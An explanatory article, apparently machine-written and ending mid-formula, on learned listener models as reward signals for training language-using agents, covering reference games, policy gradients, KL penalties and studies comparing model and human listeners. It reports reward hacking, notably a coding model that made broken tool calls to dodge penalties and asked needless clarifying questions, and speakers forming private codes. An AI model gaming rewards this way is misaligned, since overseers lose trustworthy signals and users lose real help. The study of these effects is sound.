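# Learned listener models as a substitute for human feedback in training language-using agents

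## What is a learned listener?

A learned listener is a trained model that receives a message and acts on it. Its success or failure supplies the reward for training another model, the speaker. Researchers use learned listeners to train agents that must communicate well enough for someone to act on what they say. The speaker is rewarded when its words lead the listener to the right choice, whereas imitating text alone would teach it only what people tend to write about a picture, for example. A human listener would be ideal, but human feedback is slow and expensive, so a model usually takes the person's place during training and people test the result at the end.

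Learned listeners are used in image captioning, in simulations of how languages arise, and in training assistants, where a language model plays the user. The simplest way to see how they work is through a small task called the reference game.

### The reference game

Two players, a speaker and a listener, see the same set of images. Only the speaker knows which image is the target; the rest are distractors. The speaker produces a message, and the listener uses it to pick an image. Communication succeeds if the listener picks the target.

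Suppose a listener sees images of a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, and has to pick out the red circle. "The red shape" is a true description of the target, but it also describes the square, so the listener can only guess between the two. "The red circle" describes only the target. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White et al., 2021) uses these two phrases to distinguish a literal description from a useful one. A model that has learned only from captions may well produce "the red shape", because its training gave it no information about the other images the listener would see.

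The choice of words matters with human players too. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used cartoon scenes that already had several captions each and paired every target with one similar distractor. Human listeners picked the target 81% of the time when a human speaker sent one of its captions at random, and 97% of the time when the speaker could see the distractor and choose a caption accordingly. The captions were ordinary English in both conditions, and only the choice among them differed. The percentages are rough, since each condition had only 50 rounds.

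A listener can also pick an object by pointing. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026), only the speaker sees a box drawn around one object in a photograph, and the listener succeeds if it points to a spot inside that box.

The game goes back to the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver acts on the signal, and both gain if the act suits the state. Signals have no preset meaning, and any pairing of signals with states works as long as both players keep to it.

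A second source of the idea is the Rational Speech Acts framework, a family of models of how people choose and interpret words by reasoning about each other. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes a speaker who imagines a literal listener and values an utterance by the log of the probability that this listener gives to the intended object, minus the utterance's cost. In the example, the literal listener gives the red circle a probability of one half after "the red shape" and one after "the red circle". With equal costs and the standard setting, the speaker therefore says "the red circle" twice as often as "the red shape".

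Human speakers fit their words to their partner. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) cites an older experiment in which people describing postcards of New York used only place names with partners they took for New Yorkers and fuller descriptions with everyone else. A speaker in training does the same with a neural network as its partner.

### The listener and the speaker's loss

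Wang and colleagues write the listener as a probability for each image, given the message:

$$L(t \mid u) \propto \exp\big(f(i_t) \cdot g(u)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the message and $i_t$ is the image in position $t$. The network $f$ turns an image into a list of numbers, and $g$ turns the message into a list of the same length. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score when the image and message match. The exponential makes every score positive, and $\propto$ means that each score is then divided by the total over all the images so that the probabilities add up to one.

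In an example with invented scores, "the red circle" scores 3 with the red circle and 1 with each of the other images, so the listener gives the target a probability of 79%. "The red shape" scores 2 with both red images and 0 with the blue one, so the target's probability is 47%.

The listener acquires $f$ and $g$ from games with known answers. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 15,000 randomly generated games with simple coloured shapes, and each listener then picked the right image in at least 92% of games it had not seen. After that the speaker trains on the loss

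$$-\log L(t \mid u)$$

where $t$ is now the target and $u$ is a message the speaker has just produced. The loss is zero when the listener is certain of the target, and it grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero. For the two phrases above it comes to 0.24 and 0.76. Apart from cost, this is the quantity that the Rational Speech Acts speaker tries to improve. That framework uses it to describe how a speaker behaves, as Wang and colleagues point out, while here it is the thing the speaker trains on.

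The loss has no term for whether $u$ is true or grammatical, or for how a person would interpret it. Only the listener's training or the speaker's initialization can keep the speaker's language close to ordinary English.

### Turning success into training

Words are discrete, which makes it hard to train a speaker using a listener's answers. A small change in the speaker's weights shifts the probability of each word but usually leaves the chosen word the same, so no gradient can pass from the listener's answer back to the speaker. Wang and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the hard choice of a word with a smooth approximation, so the gradient can pass through the listener to the speaker.

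Lazaridou and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that needs only a number from the listener. The speaker samples a message, the listener picks an image, and the reward $r$ is +1 if the image is the target and −1 otherwise. The speaker's weights then move in the direction $r \, \nabla \log S(u)$, where $S(u)$ is the probability the speaker gave to its message and $\nabla \log S(u)$ is the direction that raises this probability fastest. This makes the message more likely in that situation after a success and less likely after a failure. The reward applies to the whole message, so if "the shiny red circle" succeeds, "shiny" becomes more likely along with "circle", and the speaker needs many games to learn which words helped the listener.

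The choice of reward changes what the speaker can learn from. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), failure earns 0 rather than −1, so a failed game leaves the speaker unchanged. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), a simulation in which agents name colours, uses the log of the probability the listener gave the target, which penalises a near miss less than a confident mistake. A common refinement is to subtract a baseline from the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sample several outputs for the same prompt and subtract their average reward. For example, if success earns 1 and failure −1, and three messages out of four succeed, the average is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and the failure as −1.5.

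Reward alone can pull a speaker away from ordinary usage, which researchers call language drift. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model the speaker started as. With the listener's reward put in place of a reward model's, the formula that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S_0)$$

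where $S_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log S(u) - \log S_0(u)$ over the messages the speaker now produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it climbs when the speaker favours wording that the starting model would hardly ever have used. Suppose the speaker now picks some word half the time where the starting model would have picked it once in ten thousand. The difference in logs is about 8.5. At $\beta = 0.02$, the value in Wright and Suhr's experiments, that word costs 0.17 on a reward scale running from −1 to 1. A speaker can easily afford that if the odd word wins games.

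According to Lambert, most systems that learn from human preferences still use the penalty as of 2026. Some recent recipes for tool-using agents have dropped it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert connects its smaller role to the spread of rewards from checkable answers, which are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model. A learned listener can be over-optimised in the same way as a reward model, because it is also a network trained on limited data and can be wrong.

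### Fixed and joint listeners

A learned listener can be fixed, meaning it is trained beforehand and stays unchanged while the speaker trains, or joint, meaning it keeps learning alongside the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues tried both. They updated the joint listener toward the correct image after each game, which is possible because the experimenters know the target. They trained the fixed listener on captions chosen to distinguish the target from the distractor. Wang and colleagues also used fixed listeners, and reserved some as held-out listeners, which never supplied any reward and were used only to test the finished speaker.

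Research on how languages emerge usually trains the speaker and listener together. The agents in *NeLLCom-Lex* first learn colour words separately and then update together. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, the listener sees the right answer after a failed game. It also learns to imitate the speaker's choice of word, which pulls the two toward a shared vocabulary, whatever it happens to be.

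Training a speaker and listener together is a hazard for an agent meant to talk to people, because the two can develop a private code. If the speaker starts to say "tree" for red circles, the listener can learn the new usage, and both then collect full reward. Lewis's analysis gives no grounds for calling this a failure, because the pair has a working convention. A fixed listener cannot learn such a code, but its mistakes remain throughout training, so a speaker that finds one can keep exploiting it.

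### How a listener differs from a preference reward model

Companies train chatbots using a different kind of reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A preference reward model then learns a score $R$ for each reply, which estimates how much a rater would like it. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring reply $a_1$ to reply $a_0$ is $\sigma(R(a_1) - R(a_0))$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply with a much higher score is almost certain to be.

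A learned listener receives the message and the images, but not the answer, and its feedback is the image it picks rather than an opinion of the text. A human rater shown only the red circle might find "the red shape" and "the red circle" about equally good. Shown all three images with the target marked, the rater would probably prefer the second, but would have to imagine not knowing the answer. The listener is not given the answer, so the message has to contain the information needed to identify the target.

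The same idea works without having the listener pick an image. *CapRL* (2025) treats a caption as good to the extent that it is useful, partly because captioning models trained on a scoring model learn to exploit its weaknesses, for instance by writing far too much or far too little. The judge model in *AVCap* (2026) acts as a listener, though it isn't called one. It answers detailed questions about a video using only the generated caption, and the reward depends on how well its answers match the reference answers.

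A learned listener can also generate preference data. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, sample four descriptions of a target and take the shortest one that leads a model listener to the right image. They then train the speaker to prefer it to every description that was longer or that failed. The training pairs have the same form as those from human raters, but they are based on the listener's guesses and the descriptions' word counts instead of human judgments.

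### Success with the model and success with people

Both kinds of reward are proxies in the sense used by Ackermann and colleagues, who distinguish the true reward, which designers want to raise but cannot compute, from the proxy reward, which the training algorithm raises. In a reference game, the true reward depends on whether a person picks the target, and the proxy reward depends on whether the model does. Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge that the signal should ideally come from a human interacting with the speaker, and that the learned listener approximates it.

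The listener-human gap is the speaker's success rate with the learned listener minus its success rate with people. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioning model against their fixed listener with a KL penalty. It reached 81% with that listener and 75% with people, a gap of six percentage points. The gap was negative for another of their speakers, which chose among ready-made captions and trained with a joint listener. It scored 83% with that listener and 86% with people.

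A poor speaker can still have a small gap between its success rate with the listener model and its success rate with people. In a game with two images, a speaker whose messages carry no information will score about 50% with both, so the gap will be about zero. An evaluation therefore has to report the human success rate along with the gap.

The measured gap between learned and human listeners also depends on how researchers count human success. Wright and Suhr played each message to three people and called it a success if at least two of them clicked inside the box. If each person had an independent 75% chance of understanding, the success rate under this rule would be 84%, and the gap would look nine points smaller than it does for a single listener. Human error also accounts for some of the gap. Lazaridou and colleagues' human listeners missed 3% of the hard pairs even when a human speaker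 chose the caption with the distractor in view.

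## Why is a model used where a person would be the better judge?

Lazaridou and colleagues saw human reward as the ideal, but they used people only for evaluation, with 400 judgements for each speaker. Training takes far more judgements, and Wright and Suhr published settings that make it possible to estimate what those judgements would cost.

### The price of human listeners

Wright and Suhr trained each speaker for 1,000 updates with 64 messages per update, or 64,000 messages per run. In their evaluation, people took an average of 8.22 seconds to find the target from the untrained speaker's descriptions and earned \$19.67 an hour. If people had supplied the rewards at that pace and wage, one run would have taken about 146 hours of listening and cost about \$2,900.

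This estimate is only an illustration, because listening time changes as a speaker learns to write longer or shorter messages. A second estimate is close to the first. Wright and Suhr paid \$2 for a session of up to 40 messages, or at least five cents per message, so 64,000 messages would cost at least \$3,200.

Neither figure includes the recruitment platform's fees. The study trained eight kinds of speaker with three runs each, and 24 runs at \$2,900 come to about \$69,000. Using three listeners per message, as in the evaluation, would raise the total to over \$200,000. Some of that money would be wasted, because more than a hundred of the study's 751 participants failed too many check questions and their data had to be discarded.

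### Reasons other than money

The speaker changes after every update, so people must judge each batch of 64 messages before the speaker can produce the next. With 64 people listening at once, the listening would take little more than two hours, but all of them would have to wait during each update. If an update took one minute, the waiting would add nearly 1,070 paid hours, or about \$21,000, which is seven times the cost of the listening.

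Researchers also have to search for settings that work, such as the strength of the KL penalty, and each attempt takes another training run. Wright and Suhr chose their settings using a model as the listener and brought in people afterwards. When they reused those settings on two other vision-language models, the gains did not carry over cleanly, which they attribute to not tuning the settings for each model. With human listeners, each further attempt would have cost another \$2,900.

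A model also makes controlled comparisons easier. A fixed listener that always picks its most probable image gives the same answer to the same message every time, so a difference in reward between two speakers comes from the speakers. People disagree with each other; all three of Wright and Suhr's participants agreed on only 77.4% of the items. People also learn as they go, so Lazaridou and colleagues collected judgements of dissimilar speakers in separate sessions to keep participants from adapting to the habits of one model.

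Some training signals are hard or impossible to get from a person. Gumbel-Softmax, for example, needs a gradient from the listener, which a person cannot supply. A model can also respond after every word. In some of their experiments, Wright and Suhr gave the listener model the first word of a description, then the first two, and so on, and recorded where it pointed each time. The untrained speaker's descriptions averaged about 15 words, so a person would have to guess about 15 times per description, and the earlier guesses would probably influence the later ones.

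An eye tracker could follow a person's understanding without interrupting, but few users have one. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) treats mouse movement as the signal that products can already collect at scale. In its dataset of 1,336 conversations with 59 paid workers, such behaviour varies a lot between people and depends heavily on the length of the reply, which makes it hard to interpret. Wright and Suhr avoided the problem by training a model to predict where a listener would look.

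Finally, people who give feedback early in training have to put up with a bad speaker. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, found in pilot tests that a weak starting system was likely to frustrate people, who then gave little useful feedback. They first trained their speaker on 360 games between human players, just enough to make it tolerable, and used only human listeners after that.

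### Training on human listeners in CerealBar

CerealBar is a computer game in which a leader and a follower move around a landscape and collect cards. They score a point for each set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The leader sees the whole map, while the follower sees only part of it, from ground level.

In Kojima and colleagues' experiments, the computer led and a person followed. A conventional planning program chose the cards and the route, and a neural network, the speaker, turned the follower's part of the plan into an instruction. The follower never saw the plan. After carrying out an instruction, followers looked at their path on a map and answered yes or no to whether they had followed every part of the instruction and found it correct, and to whether it was grammatical.

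Three rules turned the follower's path and answers into training examples:

- If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example for the plan.
- If both answers were yes, the instruction became a positive example for the path the follower had actually taken.
- If both answers were yes and the follower had also carried out the plan, the instruction became a positive example for the plan as well.

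Suppose the plan was to collect a yellow triangle, but the speaker wrote "take the yellow star". A follower who takes a star and answers yes twice shows that the instruction describes the path to the star well. The second rule therefore gets a useful example from a failure, but it doesn't penalise the instruction for sending the follower to the wrong card. Kojima and colleagues tried a variant that ignored the questions and penalised every missed plan. It completed about as many tasks, but followers less often reported that they had found everything correct.

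The learning problem is a contextual bandit. The system sees a situation, takes one action and learns how well that action did, but never finds out how another action would have done. Here the action is a whole instruction $x$, written in game state $s$ for a plan or path $p$, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1. Averaged over $N$ examples, the update is the one in REINFORCE with an extra weight $w_i$:

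$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, y_i \, \nabla \log P(x_i \mid s_i, p_i)$$

For a positive example the weight $w_i$ is 1, and the update is the same as in ordinary training on a human-written sentence. Negative examples need more care. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training could keep pushing a bad instruction down for ever, and the bad examples would swamp the good ones. Kojima and colleagues therefore give each negative example the weight

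$$w_i = \frac{P_{\text{now}}(x_i \mid s_i, p_i)}{P_{\text{then}}(x_i \mid s_i, p_i)}$$

where $P_{\text{then}}$ is the probability under the model that wrote the instruction. An instruction that has become ten times less likely counts a tenth as much. Because $P \, \nabla \log P = \nabla P$, the weighted update lowers the probability itself, which stops at zero. Training on negative examples without the weights produced a largely unusable system.

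The main experiment ran for 14 rounds of about 100 games each. After every round, Kojima and colleagues retrained the speaker on all the data so far. The 1,445 games contained 27,031 instructions and cost \$2,895, or about 11 cents per instruction. The share of instructions that led followers to complete the planned task rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. The original speaker scored only 45.1% when it returned for the final round, so player practice does not explain the rise. In a separate comparison, a speaker that learned from followers also completed more tasks overall than one trained on the same amount of human-written instructions.

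Over the same period, the speaker's vocabulary shrank and its sentences got shorter. Much of this was an improvement, since the speaker stopped mentioning irrelevant landmarks, but it also began to omit landmarks that followers needed. Among 100 faulty instructions from the first round, 8 left out necessary detail, compared with 26 out of 100 from the last. Faulty instructions had become much rarer by then, so the share of all instructions that left out necessary detail rose only slightly, from roughly 5.5% to 7%.

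Kojima and colleagues suggest two explanations. The speaker was retraining on more and more of its own sentences, which reinforced its word choices. The human followers may also have made up for missing detail by exploring until they found the card. If so, their exploring hid a fault in the message, and the training data recorded the message as a success. A person is a better judge than a model of whether people can act on a message, but the outcome alone does not show how much effort it took.

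The \$2,895 is almost exactly the estimate for one of Wright and Suhr's runs. Kojima and colleagues got more out of that amount by changing the deployed speaker only 13 times instead of 1,000 and by reusing every old example. Comparing the full method with four variants over seven rounds cost another \$7,165. They could not afford a full series of repeated ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time, and they describe such a series as particularly challenging because of the cost and the complex dynamics of working with people.

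### Learning from people who are using the system anyway

Researchers have to pay players because their systems have no users. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which the roles were reversed, with a person describing abstract shapes and a model selecting them. A copy of the original model then judged from the person's later remarks whether each selection had been right. Training on the selections that seemed to please the person raised the success rate from 31% to 82% in six rounds. The experiment took four weeks and cost \$11,180 for 7,230 games, and only the best of six versions went beyond the third round because of the expense. Chen and colleagues note that the same data would cost nothing on a deployed system.

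The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and is trained on whether users accept its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so showing nothing is better whenever $p$ is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours.

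Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that a model of the user always introduces some error. They can release a new version every five hours. In a test against the previous version, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the signal is noisy, and each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions.

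Composer also learned to exploit a reward that came from real people. Training at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Both problems came from how engineers had converted behaviour into reward. Using real people removes the listener model's errors, but engineers can still get this conversion wrong.

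Chat logs are harder to use because few users say plainly whether a reply worked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classed 26.5% of user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations as renewed attempts with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory reply using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. For requests without feedback, they used a learned reward model instead, which scored replies against a summary of the user's past preferences.

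Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using its content improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the weaker results to the evaluation. They had models revise flawed answers with and without feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures are uncertain because a model judged whether each complaint had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

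Don-Yehiya and colleagues' evidence from errors they planted is firmer, because agreement with the annotators was high on those errors. They selected the cases where the large model had fixed the error only with the help of (simulated) feedback, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. Model judges can therefore miss improvements that feedback makes possible, which is a reason to keep people involved even where a model is cheaper.

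A user's reply can even provide a signal for individual words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the model gave each token of its response with the probability it would have given that token if it had seen the user's next message. Training then makes a token less likely if the second probability is lower. This needs no reward model and no extra work from the user.

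### When human feedback is affordable

A company whose product has many users can now collect human feedback cheaply, as long as the users' behaviour shows whether the system succeeded. Judging a speaker this way requires knowing what its message was meant to achieve. CerealBar's software can compare the follower's path with the plan, and a navigation app could compare a driver's turns with the suggested route. An accepted code suggestion is evidence that the programmer wanted the code, but it doesn't show whether they understood a message.

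A research group without users can afford one training run with tens of thousands of human judgements, for roughly \$3,000, if it starts with a tolerable speaker and updates it in a few large rounds. The group still needs a listener model for dozens of runs, or for a thousand small updates in a row.

More efficient algorithms may reduce the number of judgements needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) matched the results of conventional preference training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, partly by choosing informative comparisons. The method still needs a learned judge, because it fits a reward model to the choices and trains the language model on that model's scores.

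## Do speakers trained on a learned listener succeed with people?

To find out whether people understand a speaker trained on a model, researchers must have people play the game with it. Two early studies did this with small recurrent networks, which were far weaker than current models. In one, training with a model partner did not measurably help people. In the other, most training methods produced speakers that people understood less well than an ordinary captioning model. The methods that helped kept the reward from changing the speaker's language.

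### GuessWhich

GuessWhich pairs a person with an answering agent that learned by playing with another model. Das, Kottur and colleagues built the original pair of models in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The answerer, which is the speaker, sees a secret image. The questioner is a listener trained jointly with the answerer, and it starts with only a one-sentence caption. It asks questions and, after each answer, predicts the image's feature vector, a list of numbers that a vision network computes from a picture.

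Both agents receive the same reward after round $k$:

$$r_k = d(\hat{y}_{k-1}, y) - d(\hat{y}_k, y)$$

Here $y$ is the true vector, $\hat{y}_k$ is the questioner's prediction after round $k$, and $d$ is the distance between two vectors. If one exchange cuts the distance from 10 to 7 and the next raises it to 8, the rewards are 3 and −1. They add up to 2, the total improvement over the dialogue. Das and colleagues trained on the separate rewards because the total does not distinguish the good exchange from the bad one.

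The agents first learned to imitate human conversations about images, then gradually moved to learning from reward through self-play. Self-play improved the average rank of the correct image in a pool of about 10,000 from roughly 1,000 to roughly 500. When people read the agents' finished conversations and looked for the image among 16, its average rank also improved, from 3.70 with the pair trained only by imitation to 2.73 with the self-play pair.

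In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), people asked the questions themselves, unlike the earlier participants, who only read. Each player saw a computer-generated caption and a pool of similar images, and asked the answerer nine questions. The player then clicked on images until they found the secret one, so the number of clicks gave its rank. Players earned a bonus for finding it early. Half of them talked to the supervised answerer and half to the self-play version, and the game was otherwise the same.

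The 56 players completed ten games each, 560 in all. The average rank was 6.86 with the supervised answerer and 7.19 with the self-play answerer (lower is better). The difference was not significant (Mann–Whitney test, p = 0.44). Players also rated the two answerers about equally on accuracy, consistency, detail, fluency, and understanding of the image and the questions.

Self-play may have improved the rank by up to 0.43 places or worsened it by up to 1.09. This range comes from the 95% margins on the two averages, which are 0.53 and 0.55. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the rule for the difference between two independent results, which is to take the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Here that gives a margin of 0.76. The real range is probably wider, because each player contributed ten games and everyone played the same ten pools. Miller shows that treating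 related results as independent can make the margin much too small.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ran the game with model questioners. With the supervised questioner, training the answerer by self-play improved the rank only from 5.6 to 5.3. The self-play questioner gave a rank of 4.7 with either answerer. Nearly all of the pair's improvement therefore came from better questions. The games with human players left out this improvement because people asked their own questions.

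GuessWhich is often cited, rightly, as a warning that success between models need not carry over to people. It is weak evidence that the answerer had picked up habits only a model could follow, since self-play had hardly made it more useful to any partner. The 560 games rule out a benefit as large as the pair's whole improvement of 0.9 places, but not a benefit of 0.3 places. A listener trained jointly with the speaker can raise the shared reward by getting better at its own job, and it is impossible to tell from the pair's score which of the two has improved.

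### Ways of combining reward with language

Lazaridou and colleagues could learn more about the speaker because they also scored all their English-using speakers with the same fixed listener. Their game used cartoon scenes from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 captioned pictures. They kept a tenth for testing and made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs. In the difficult pairs, the target and distractor look alike. These pairs are more informative because every speaker scored above 90% with its joint listener on the easy ones.

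The simplest speaker learned only from reward, with nothing tying its symbols to English. It started with 100 meaningless symbols and sent ten per message.

At the other extreme, a captioning model that saw the target but not the distractor learned only to imitate the human captions. Lazaridou and colleagues generated its captions either by taking the most probable word at each step or by sampling 20 captions and keeping the most probable one.

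Reward fine-tuning starts from this captioner and updates its weights with REINFORCE. The speaker still receives only the target, because the captioner has no input for a second image. It can learn what kinds of caption tend to separate similar scenes, but it cannot fit a caption to the particular distractor the listener is given. Lazaridou and colleagues tried reward fine-tuning with and without a KL penalty.

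In multi-task training, the speaker learns from captions and reward at the same time. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{caption}}$$

where $L_{\text{caption}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the words of a human caption. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in one version and 1 in another. Captions keep pulling the speaker towards English, but the reward can still change every weight that produces a word.

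The rerankers instead keep the captioner's weights frozen and have it generate 20 captions. A second, smaller network learns from the reward which one to send. This network receives both images, so it can take the distractor into account, but it cannot generate captions itself.

Lazaridou and colleagues built two rerankers. The product of experts gives caption $u$ the probability

$$S(u) \propto Q(u) \, S_0(u)^{\lambda}$$

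where $S_0(u)$ is the captioner's probability for $u$ and $Q(u)$ is a preference learned from reward, given both images and the identity of the target. With $\lambda = 0$, the captioner's probabilities drop out and it only supplies the candidates. With $\lambda = 1$, a caption also has to be one that the captioner finds likely.

The noisy-channel reranker uses

$$S(u) \propto \hat{L}(t \mid u) \, S_0(u)$$

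where $\hat{L}(t \mid u)$ is the speaker's own estimate of the chance that a listener will pick the target $t$ after hearing $u$. Suppose the captioner proposes "Jenny is smiling", which is true of both pictures, with probability 0.6, and "Jenny is holding a ball", which is true only of the target, with probability 0.4. If the estimated chances of success are 0.5 and 0.95, the products are 0.30 and 0.38. Scaled to add up to one, they give the second caption a 56% chance of being sent.

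This is close to the Rational Speech Acts speaker, except that the speaker learns its model of the listener from rewards. The way $\hat{L}$ is computed may also explain some of the reranker's success. $Q$ can be high for a caption because of any feature that earns reward, whereas $\hat{L}$ scores the words against each picture separately and depends on how much better they fit one than the other.

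### Results with three listeners

The table gives the percentage of difficult pairs on which each speaker succeeded. All the reward-trained speakers learned with a joint listener, and at this stage the fixed listener was used only to test them. There is no fixed-listener score for the reward-only speaker, whose symbols are not English words.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
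|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward only | 98 | – | 50 |
| Captioning only, greedy | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Captioning only, best of 20 samples | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 82 | 63 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 94 | 71 | 71 |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 90 | 69 | 69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92 | 81 | 81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91 | 83 | 78 |
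| Noisy channel | 83 | 84 | 86 |

The reward-only speaker did best with its partner and worst with people, who could only guess because nobody had taught them its code. The multi-task speakers' results are more troubling, because those speakers learned from human captions throughout. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the multi-task speaker's success rate was 17 points higher than the greedy captioner's with the joint listener but 7 points lower with people.

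The fine-tuned speaker did worse than the plain captioner with people too. Adding a KL penalty recovered some of the loss, raising human success from 62% to 69%, but it also left the speaker hardly better than the captioner when paired with the listener it was trained with.

Only the rerankers matched or exceeded the captioner's 78% with people. The noisy channel reranker scored 86%, close to the 87% of a simple program that picked the human caption of the target with the least word overlap with the distractor's captions. The reranker chose from the captioner's output rather than from human captions.

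With 400 judgements, a success rate near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about four points. By Miller's rule, the noisy channel's 8-point lead over the greedy captioner has a margin of 5 points. Lazaridou and colleagues also found this lead significant (p < 0.005). The product of experts' 3-point lead is well within the margin of error. The multi-task speaker's 7-point deficit has a margin of 6 points, but people judged it in a different session from the captioner, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap.

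### Before and after training on the fixed listener

The fixed listener's scores were often close to people's. They matched to the percentage point for four of the nine English-using speakers, and the largest error was eight points. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that its scores differed significantly between messages people had understood and messages they had misunderstood. The listener therefore looked like a good substitute for people as a source of reward, and the researchers used it to retrain four speakers.

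| Speaker | Fixed listener, before | Fixed listener, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 77 | 81 | 69 | 75 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 71 | 80 | 71 | 68 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81 | 93 | 81 | 86 |
| Noisy channel | 84 | 88 | 86 | 87 |

The fixed listener was held out from all four speakers until retraining, when it became the source of their reward. With retraining, the speakers' average score with this listener rose from 78% to 86%, while their average success with people rose from 77% to 79%. The product of experts gained 12 points with the listener and 5 with people, and the multi-task speaker gained 9 with the listener but lost 3 with people.

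None of the four changes in human success is clearly different from zero on its own. Assuming each retrained speaker also received 400 judgements, the margin of error is just over 5 points for the product of experts' 5-point gain and 6 points for the multi-task speaker's 3-point loss. That loss is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that the fixed listener made the multi-task speaker worse.

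The comparison between the two listeners is firmer. Assuming that the fixed listener played all 1,000 difficult pairs, its score for the multi-task speaker rose by 12 points more than human success did, with a margin of error of 7. The excess was 7 points for the product of experts, with a margin of 6, and averaged 5 points across all four speakers, with a margin of about 3. The listener's scores therefore came to overstate how well these speakers communicated, although the fine-tuned and noisy-channel speakers show no clear effect individually.

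These margins assume that the judgements are independent. They would be wider if the same people gave several judgements each, and could be narrower if the speakers were compared on the same image pairs. They also leave out variation between training runs, since Lazaridou and colleagues report one result per speaker.

The "before" speakers had already trained on a joint listener, so the table compares training on one listener with training on another. Some of the gains with people may come from dropping the private conventions learned with the first listener. The greedy captioner is a better baseline because it had never received a reward. Compared with it, the retrained speakers gained between 7 and 20 points with the fixed listener. With people, the product of experts gained 8 points and the noisy channel 9, while the fine-tuned speaker lost 3 and the multi-task speaker lost 10.

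### Why a good predictor became less reliable

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe several ways this happens, and two of them fit the speakers well.

Selection error is one reason a speaker's messages can work less well with people than the listener's scores suggest. Training picks messages that the listener scores highly. Some of these are easy for people to understand, and others are messages the listener happens to overrate. The chosen messages should still be better than average, because the listener's score is partly related to how well people understand them.

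A formula from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, makes this exact for a simple case. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ is the error. If both follow a joint normal distribution around zero, the average goal among cases whose measure exceeds a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c} \, m$$

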